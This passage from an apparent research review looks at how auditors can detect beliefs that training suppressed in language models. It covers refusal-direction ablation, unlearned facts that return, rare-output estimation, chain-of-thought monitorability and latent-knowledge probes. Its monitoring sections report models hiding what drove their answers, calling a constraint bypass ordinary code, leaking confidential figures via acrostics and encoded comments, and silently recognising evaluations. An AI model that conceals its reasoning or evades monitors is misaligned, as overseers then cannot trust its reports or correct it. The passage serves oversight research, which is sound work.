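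The 11 directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each direction at the chosen strength made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 92% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral disapproval to terse confusion.

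Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Removing one computed from a single kind of refusal reversed between 0% and 14% of the refusals in a pooled test in Gemma, and between about 1% and 74% in Qwen 7B. Removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama 3 8B. Joad and colleagues also report that refusals on safety topics collapse when they remove the safety direction. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction reversed 2% to 14% of refusals.

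One direction can switch off most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, provided that researchers compute it from a broad enough sample, but refusal has more than one internal component. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. They cite related work on refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress other ones. An auditor who removes one suppressing direction and still gets no night-vision warning therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the fact, since a second mechanism may be blocking it.

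### The first few tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined where in a reply safety training has its effect. It compared the next-token predictions of chat models and their base models at each point in prewritten harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Starting the Llama 2 base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" also reduced the share that were harmful from 68.6% to 2.1%.

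Qi and colleagues explain that a model that reliably starts with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuation, so reinforcement learning has little chance to penalize it.

Later work supports the finding for standard training but shows that developers can avoid the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the finding as established and describes a training method that spreads the difference over a stage in which the model assesses the request. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe replies in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO scored 3.3 on average and a staged version scored 9.0, so standard training does affect tokens past the opening, but more weakly than staged training.

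A model seems to keep detecting harm in a reply even after this detection stops affecting the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A probe on the activations at those markers could distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly later in the reply.

A warning about night vision can appear anywhere in a reply, so training needn't suppress it at the start. But Qi and colleagues' explanation that training has little effect on predictions in contexts the model seldom reaches also applies to this warning.

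### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose chosen facts, for example to protect someone's privacy. It is a demanding test of what information survives fine-tuning, because the developers are deliberately trying to remove it.

Deeb and Roger compiled a list of major 20th-century events and their years, and divided it into five parts. They applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B for all five parts, retrained the model on four (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth (157 facts). The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model does well on the fifth part, the information must have remained in its weights after unlearning. They also ran the test on two sets of exam-style questions.

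One study tested three kinds of unlearning: increasing the model's error on the facts to be removed, scrambling its activations on related text, and training it on wrong answers. The settings used reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. Retraining then recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining for all three methods. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of the recovered accuracy, but most of the information was clearly still in the model.

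The third method was in effect an attempt to overwrite the true answers, and it failed. However, Deeb and Roger trained the model on every wrong option for each question, so it had no single alternative to believe. Training on one consistent false answer might displace the true one more thoroughly.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a useful control for such tests, a model that was never trained on the facts. This model should not produce them after harmless fine-tuning on other data, whereas unlearned models tend to. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies how this recovery happens in networks simple enough to analyse one logical clause at a time. When the researchers trained these networks on unrelated clauses, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not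 cause. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to block a fact from the output while the fact remains in the model.

Recovering unlearned knowledge doesn't always require retraining. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) computed steering vectors from English questions alone, and these vectors brought back unlearned knowledge in other languages too, to varying degrees. This is a best case, because the researchers tuned the vectors' strength on the facts they wanted to recover, which an auditor who doesn't know what is missing could not do.

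### Facts that models store but do not produce

Some facts stay out of a model's answers even though nobody tried to remove them. *Inside-Out*, which reported the answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, proposes a way to measure this. It scores correct and incorrect answers to each question and defines knowledge, K, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

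One study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A probe gave a higher K than every output score tested, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it.

One question in *Inside-Out* was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but rated it only 46.5% likely to be correct. *Inside-Out* describes this as perfect knowledge, which claims too much, because ranking an answer first is weaker than believing it.

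Larger models show a similar gap between storage and recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' outputs. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first.

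A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it succeeds on all four questions. This difference inflates the gap between storage and knowledge, because a model with somewhat erratic answers would show a gap anyway. Letting the models reason before answering provides better evidence. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may need only the right prompt.

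*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2 because its training data is public, which made it possible to check that the models had seen each fact. For rare facts, the paper reports a probe score of 84% but only 54% correct answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an uninformative probe would score about 50%, while guessing on a multiple-choice question usually scores less. The gap also narrowed with model size. On facts from web text, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 70% correctly and had a probe score of 83%, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered 80% correctly and had a probe score of 78%.

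*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also favours activations, in larger models of up to 70 billion parameters. A simple linear model, trained on their activations with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers did. Two 2026 papers found that activations add little once the outputs are fully used. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding activations raised a standard measure of error detection, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by between 0.002 and 0.06. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adding them improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points at most. It is therefore well established that models store facts they fail to state, but less clear how often activations reveal facts that thorough questioning would miss.

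None of this shows that fine-tuning caused the gap. *Inside-Out* tested only chat models, not their base versions, and a fact that appeared once in pretraining may never have been easy to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) even describes reinforcement learning that made models recall stored facts more reliably, by rewarding their rare correct attempts.

### Longer and heavier training

Most of the evidence that knowledge survives fine-tuning comes from light training, and heavier training can do lasting damage. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied unlearning to Yi 6B and Qwen 2.5 7B, once or in up to 100 successive rounds. After a single round, brief retraining on the removed material restored Yi's accuracy to about 77% with some methods, close to the original 78.9%. With enough rounds and large enough updates, some models never recovered, but they had usually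 also lost much of what they were supposed to keep. In one case, a model seemed to permanently lose only the targeted material. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that recovery became less complete as the share of unlearned material rose from 10% to 50%.

Which facts survive also depends on the unlearning method and on how the model learned them. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the facts most closely connected to others were the most likely to survive one method and the least likely to survive another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both images and text lost facts planted by fine-tuning much faster than facts from pretraining, so experiments with planted facts may underestimate how well knowledge from pretraining survives.

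*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tries to predict from activations alone whether an unlearned fact can still be recovered. One of its measures correlated at −0.89 with how well prompting restored the facts. That result comes from 15 training runs and a search through every layer, so it needs replication before an auditor could rely on it.

None of these experiments followed a belief through the long reward training that commercial models undergo. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model's internal handling of French eventually decayed too, so a suppressed belief might not survive such training.

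## Why a model's outputs are not enough to find a suppressed belief

If the night-vision fact survives training, an auditor might hope to find it by reading enough of the chatbot's replies. This can fail for five reasons:

- The warning may be too rare to turn up.
- It may appear only in conversations that nobody tries.
- Its absence has several possible explanations.
- Training shapes what the chatbot says about itself as well as what it says about drugs.
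- Its written reasoning may leave out whatever led to the answer.

Some of these problems yield to a larger budget and others don't.

### How many clean replies are enough

Suppose a share p of the replies about Dorvexin contain the warning, and an auditor draws n replies independently. The chance that none of them contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n clean replies leave plausible, set this chance to 5%:

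(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n sampled replies reveals the belief, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model reveals it at a rate below about 3/n. After 300 such replies, that limit is 1%. The auditor would need about 8,100 to rule out a rate of one in 2,700, which a one-point penalty could produce, and 3.3 million to rule out one in 1.1 million.

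The auditor needs more replies if the grading is imperfect. If an automatic classifier catches four warnings in five, the auditor needs about 10,100 replies instead of 8,100. If the classifier also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms in those 10,100 replies, and it will catch about three real warnings if they occur at the rate used above.

Rarity is still the easiest of the five problems to overcome. At 300 tokens each, 8,100 replies come to about 2.4 million tokens, which is a small job for a developer. A developer can also search its own logs, where a million conversations about the drug would contain about 370 warnings at a rate of one in 2,700.

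The calculation assumes that the auditor has already named the idea. For ideas that nobody has named, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species, gives a rough idea of how much is missing but not what it is. If 40 ideas have each turned up exactly once in 8,000 replies, the next reply has about a 40 in 8,000 chance of containing a new one.

The bound also holds only for the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. Combining 20 languages, 50 occupations and 10 ways of asking gives 10,000 kinds of prompt, and getting the same bound for each would take 81 million replies in total.

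### Forecasting from the likeliest prompts

A prompt that produces no warning in ten tries may still have a small chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it to predict what a model will do on many more prompts than anyone has tested.

An auditor can estimate the elicitation probability by drawing many replies to one prompt. An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can instead calculate the probability of a particular sentence, such as "It can impair night vision", in one pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Jones and colleagues mostly used this method, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same warning.

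A few prompts usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, so the forecast uses only those. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p, and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three shapes for the top end of such a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the top end is close to a straight line:

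log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and each tenfold increase in n divides it by the same factor. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts about Dorvexin and obtains the first two rows of this table. The factor is then 6/4, or 1.5, and the other two rows follow from it.

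| n | Chance of a warning that one prompt in n exceeds | −log₁₀ Q(n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

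The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, then the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. An auditor could not tell in advance whether a forecast was one of these. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten data points make the result sensitive to which prompts were sampled. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

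### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied a narrower problem in models with only one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. The true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Because the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could measure these rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then compared methods for estimating the rates with only 65,536 runs of the model.

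One family of methods, importance sampling, deliberately tests too many of the promising inputs and then corrects for it. If p(x) is the ordinary frequency of input x, q(x) its frequency in the test, and 1(x) equals 1 when the output appears and 0 otherwise, then

true rate = average of 1(x) × p(x)/q(x) over inputs drawn from q

For example, suppose one user in 10,000 mentions night shifts, and the chatbot gives the night-vision warning to 30% of those users and nobody else. An auditor who mentions night shifts in half of the test prompts will see the warning in 15% of replies. Real users mention night shifts only 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, times as often as the test prompts do, so the auditor multiplies 0.15 by 0.0002 and correctly estimates that three users in 100,000 get the warning. A few hundred prompts are enough to get close to this figure.

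The auditor in this example already knew that night shifts mattered. Wu and Hilton instead searched for promising inputs automatically by calculating how each input token affected the score of the target token. This requires access to the model's weights, so it is not a black-box method. If the search finds no input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero.

The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need a triggering input. For its main version, Wu and Hilton ran the model on a set of inputs, split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both families beat ordinary sampling.

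*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both importance sampling and activation extrapolation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Activation extrapolation treats two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

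Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that splits one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones, just as a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's most likely output. It replaces the rest with copies of the ones it kept, shifts the copies slightly while keeping them typical of the model, and repeats until the target is the most likely output. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

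The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the new method did better than the older ones in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's error measure penalizes underestimates more. It equals r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. On measures like this, the older extrapolation method can score better because it tends to overestimate. That would suit an auditor who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real effect.

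These experiments all concern a single target token in a model with at most four layers. But a chatbot can word a warning about night vision in hundreds of ways, and the auditor still has to know that night vision is the subject.

### Conditions that nobody tries

A behavior's overall rate is the share of conversations that trigger it, multiplied by its rate in those conversations. If a test includes no triggering conversations, the behavior's absence from the replies is no evidence about how often it occurs when triggered. The chatbot might mention night vision only to users who write in Finnish, or only after a long discussion of driving, and a million short questions in English would not reveal it.

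Developers acknowledge that testing a model's outputs can miss problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its strongest models, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested, and it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic tried to measure this unstated recognition in Claude Mythos Preview.

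Auditors can reduce the gap by testing on realistic material. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, a behavior that never appeared in 54,000 tasks would have a rate below about one in 18,000, if the monitor could detect it. That would be strong evidence about coding tasks at OpenAI, but a hospital could learn little from it about what the model leaves out when a nurse asks about an allergy drug.

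### Two models with the same answers

Collecting more replies also does little to show why the chatbot omits the warning. If it never learned the night-vision fact, all 300 replies are certain to omit the warning. If training suppressed the warning to one reply in 2,700, there is still an 89% chance that all 300 omit it. That result therefore favours ignorance over suppression by only 1.12 to 1. It doesn't distinguish either explanation from a third, that the model has the fact but treats it as irrelevant to the test questions.

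It is easy to construct two models that no test on a fixed list of prompts can tell apart. Let h(x) be the final activation that an ignorant model computes for prompt x, and let W be the matrix that turns it into a score for every possible next token. The second model has the same weights plus one extra number, k, which equals 1 because this model represents Dorvexin as bad for night vision. Its scores are

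W h(x) + g(x) k u

where u is a vector that favours words about night vision and g(x) is a gate, a number that depends on the prompt. If the gate is 0 for every prompt on the list and 1 for questions from lorry drivers, the two models give identical replies throughout the test, but only the second relies on the fact.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a clean case, though the GPT-2 model that kept its toxic vectors but stopped activating them came fairly close.

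If the gate were 0 for every possible prompt, k would never affect an output, so it would be stored information and not a belief in the functional sense. A belief should therefore affect some reply, and an auditor with unlimited prompts could in principle find that reply.

A model's answer can have more than one explanation. A chatbot that advises a night-shift driver against Dorvexin may be relying on the fact that the drug impairs night vision, or only on the fact that it causes drowsiness. To find out which, the auditor could ask the chatbot to choose between Dorvexin and a second drug that is just as sedating but doesn't affect vision. A chatbot that hasn't learned about the night-vision effect should favor neither drug. But to design this test, the auditor must already suspect that effect.

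### Asking the model directly

Asking the chatbot whether Dorvexin affects night vision, or whether it is leaving anything out, may not reveal a suppressed belief. The answer comes from the same weights as its other replies, and reward training can change it in the same way. Suppose the chatbot would originally have answered yes 90% of the time, and the scoring model gives "no" one point more than "yes". With β = 0.25, the odds of a yes fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.16 to 1, so the chatbot says yes only 14% of the time. An auditor who asks once will probably get a no. Asking 20 times will probably produce about three yeses, but a model that is guessing could give the same mixture.

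A denial is especially weak evidence when developers have trained the model to give it, as with the Gemma test model that denied knowing the user's gender. Similarly, a chatbot trained to deny being conscious will deny it whether or not it is conscious.

A confirmation may be a false positive, because a model trained to please users may agree with a leading question about a drug it has no information about. A simple control is to ask the same question about hearing, balance and taste. If the chatbot answers yes only for night vision, that is some evidence that it associates the drug with night vision. Its answer to "Are you leaving anything out?" is harder to check, since it may have no information about what its training suppressed.

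### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model relied on the night-vision fact when choosing a drug, the fact might appear in its chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that reading this text has worked well for detecting misbehavior, but warn that it may stop working as training methods, data and scale change.

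To track this, Guan and colleagues proposed tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests are of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The monitor identifies the steps that the model took on a problem with few possible solutions.
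- **Outcome property.** The monitor judges whether the result has a certain property, such as code that games its own tests.

The intervention tests most closely resemble a search for an unstated belief, because researchers know that something affected the answer and can check whether the text mentions it.

OpenAI applied these tests to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, often with the relevant evidence weakened or missing, and more often wrote almost nothing. When Astra reasoned at length, most of this difference disappeared.

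The gap remained on two of the tests, one of which used health questions. On that test, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. An auditor who trusted that reasoning would misunderstand why the answers shifted. On some coding tasks, Astra described a trick for getting round a constraint as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI does not assume that this was deliberate concealment.

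Anthropic reports a similar trend in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which states that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalizing its reasoning. This ability doesn't show how often the model reasons silently, but Lindsey gives it as a reason to worry that monitoring outputs and written reasoning will become less effective, and to develop monitors that read activations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought "is progressively diminishing".

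OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Recalling one side effect of one drug is such a task. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

Training can also affect the reasoning text directly. Developers who want it to stay informative try to withhold it from the scoring system, since training may otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this safeguard failed in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that the failure greatly reduces confidence in that model's reasoning as a guide to its intentions. Training on those episodes could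 have made the reasoning misleading, but the 8% figure doesn't show that it did.

### What outputs can still reveal

Auditors still have good reasons to start with outputs. In experiments with test models, many planted traits show up in ordinary replies, and tools that use only outputs often outperform tools that read activations. One likely reason is that suppression is rarely complete, and another language model can search thousands of replies for oddities. However, planted traits may be easier to find than accidental ones, because researchers usually use many examples to train them into the model.

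Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, which is a point in favour of outputs. When Astra's reasoning on the health questions left out the influence of the researchers' change, its final answers acknowledged that influence more often than Sol's did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better score in one test to its being worse at hiding a violation. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, Sol through subtle means such as acrostics and image captions, and Astra usually in conspicuous encoded comments.

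Access to activations does not remove all five problems either. An auditor still has to choose a prompt that makes the model compute the relevant fact, and most probes can find only what someone has trained them to find. A positive reading can also be ambiguous, as with the probe that may have recognised the source of a patient's message instead of the hazard in it. Activations help most clearly when a belief rarely shows up in the model's outputs. If the chatbot represents the night-vision problem whenever it processes the word "Dorvexin", its activations on a single prompt could reveal a fact that might not appear in 8,000 replies.

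## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and probes that look for truth

To find out whether the chatbot has the night-vision fact, an auditor could train a probe on questions whose answers people can check, then apply it to questions they can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this could fail even if the probe made no mistakes in training. Much later work on probes builds on this report, which came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group.

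### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video from a camera so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look as if the diamond were still there.

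To predict that video, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers could add a second output, the reporter, which reads that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

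| Case | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases appear in training, so both reporters get the same score. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them. A probe for drug side effects has the same ambiguity. If an auditor trains it on effects that pharmacists can confirm, it might learn to read either what the chatbot represents as true or what the chatbot represents pharmacists as believing. These differ whenever the chatbot has learned something that pharmacists haven't.

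Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposed remedy as soon as they could describe a coherent case in which it would fail. One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one that an ordinary observer wouldn't think to check. A reporter that simulates this observer would give a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would still match the operator's labels. That reporter would fail later if the system exploited a fact about transistors that no human understands.

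Another remedy is to penalize complicated reporters, because simulating a person's whole picture of the world seems more complicated than looking up where the predictor stores the diamond's position. However, the direct translator has to grow with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends only on how people think. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, picking out "the diamond" could be more complicated than simulating a person.

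They also considered checking the reporter's answers on different inputs against each other. They suspected that a bad reporter could always produce a false account that passes the checks, though they thought their argument was far from conclusive. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. This fails if the reporter chooses at random among the accounts that fit the video. Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution exists for the worst case.

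### Contrast-consistent search

A method that works only on current models would still be useful to an auditor. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, so the probe has no human answers to imitate. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

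For each yes–no question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes", x⁺, and one that answers "No", x⁻. They run both through the model and record an activation for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation h into a probability that the text is true:

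p(x) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An automatic procedure adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve this, so the confidence loss penalizes that. Four possible probes would score as follows on the question "Does Dorvexin impair night vision?".

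| p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the top row, a fairly confident yes. The bottom row gives 0.15, a fairly confident no, with the same loss. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses labels, but very little information from them.

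"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets with models that are small by today's standards, such as T5 and GPT-J. Average accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correcting for a bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers.

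In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models' outputs, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging evidence that a probe could stay accurate when a model's outputs didn't. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the outputs, so the extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate errors. They did not test any model that had learned to deceive.

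### Many features satisfy the same losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two losses don't single out truth. Let h(q) be any yes–no property of a question q, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its losses are

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

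confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. The loss can't go below zero, so a perfect letter-counting probe has the same loss as a perfect truth probe. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If you replace each probability p with 1 − p wherever a probe's answer differs from the one you want, the new probe gives whatever answers you chose, and a slightly corrected version of the loss stays the same.

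These theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training may favour truth for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which feature training finds in practice. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and these differed from the others only in their random starting values.

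An auditor could keep stray words like "banana" out of prompts, but other people's opinions are harder to remove. When the prompt said that Alice thought a review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler test, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always mislabels texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else. Simpler methods that look for the largest differences between activations were mostly unaffected by this prompt, though not by the earlier ones.

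Farquhar and colleagues argue that better consistency checks won't solve the problem, because a capable model also represents what many people believe, and those beliefs are mostly consistent too. This is the same problem as the human simulator, except that the simulator is now a direction in the activations. Their experiments don't quite show that the probes read Alice's beliefs because, as they point out, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. Their objection to the losses holds under either explanation of the results.

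### Models that err when they see "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes on models trained to give false answers, which Burns and colleagues had not done. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions.

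They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to predict either. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually still matched the truth on Bob's prompts. In later layers, some probes matched the model's false output instead.

To measure success, Mallen and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovers:

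share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's correct answers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, since auditors will usually have labels only for easy questions. The AUROC in that test was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the best probe.

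| Probe | Share of the gap recovered, easy Alice to hard Bob |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on paired statements | 75% |
| Difference in means on paired statements | 72% |
| Difference in means on single prompts | 69% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, trained on easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

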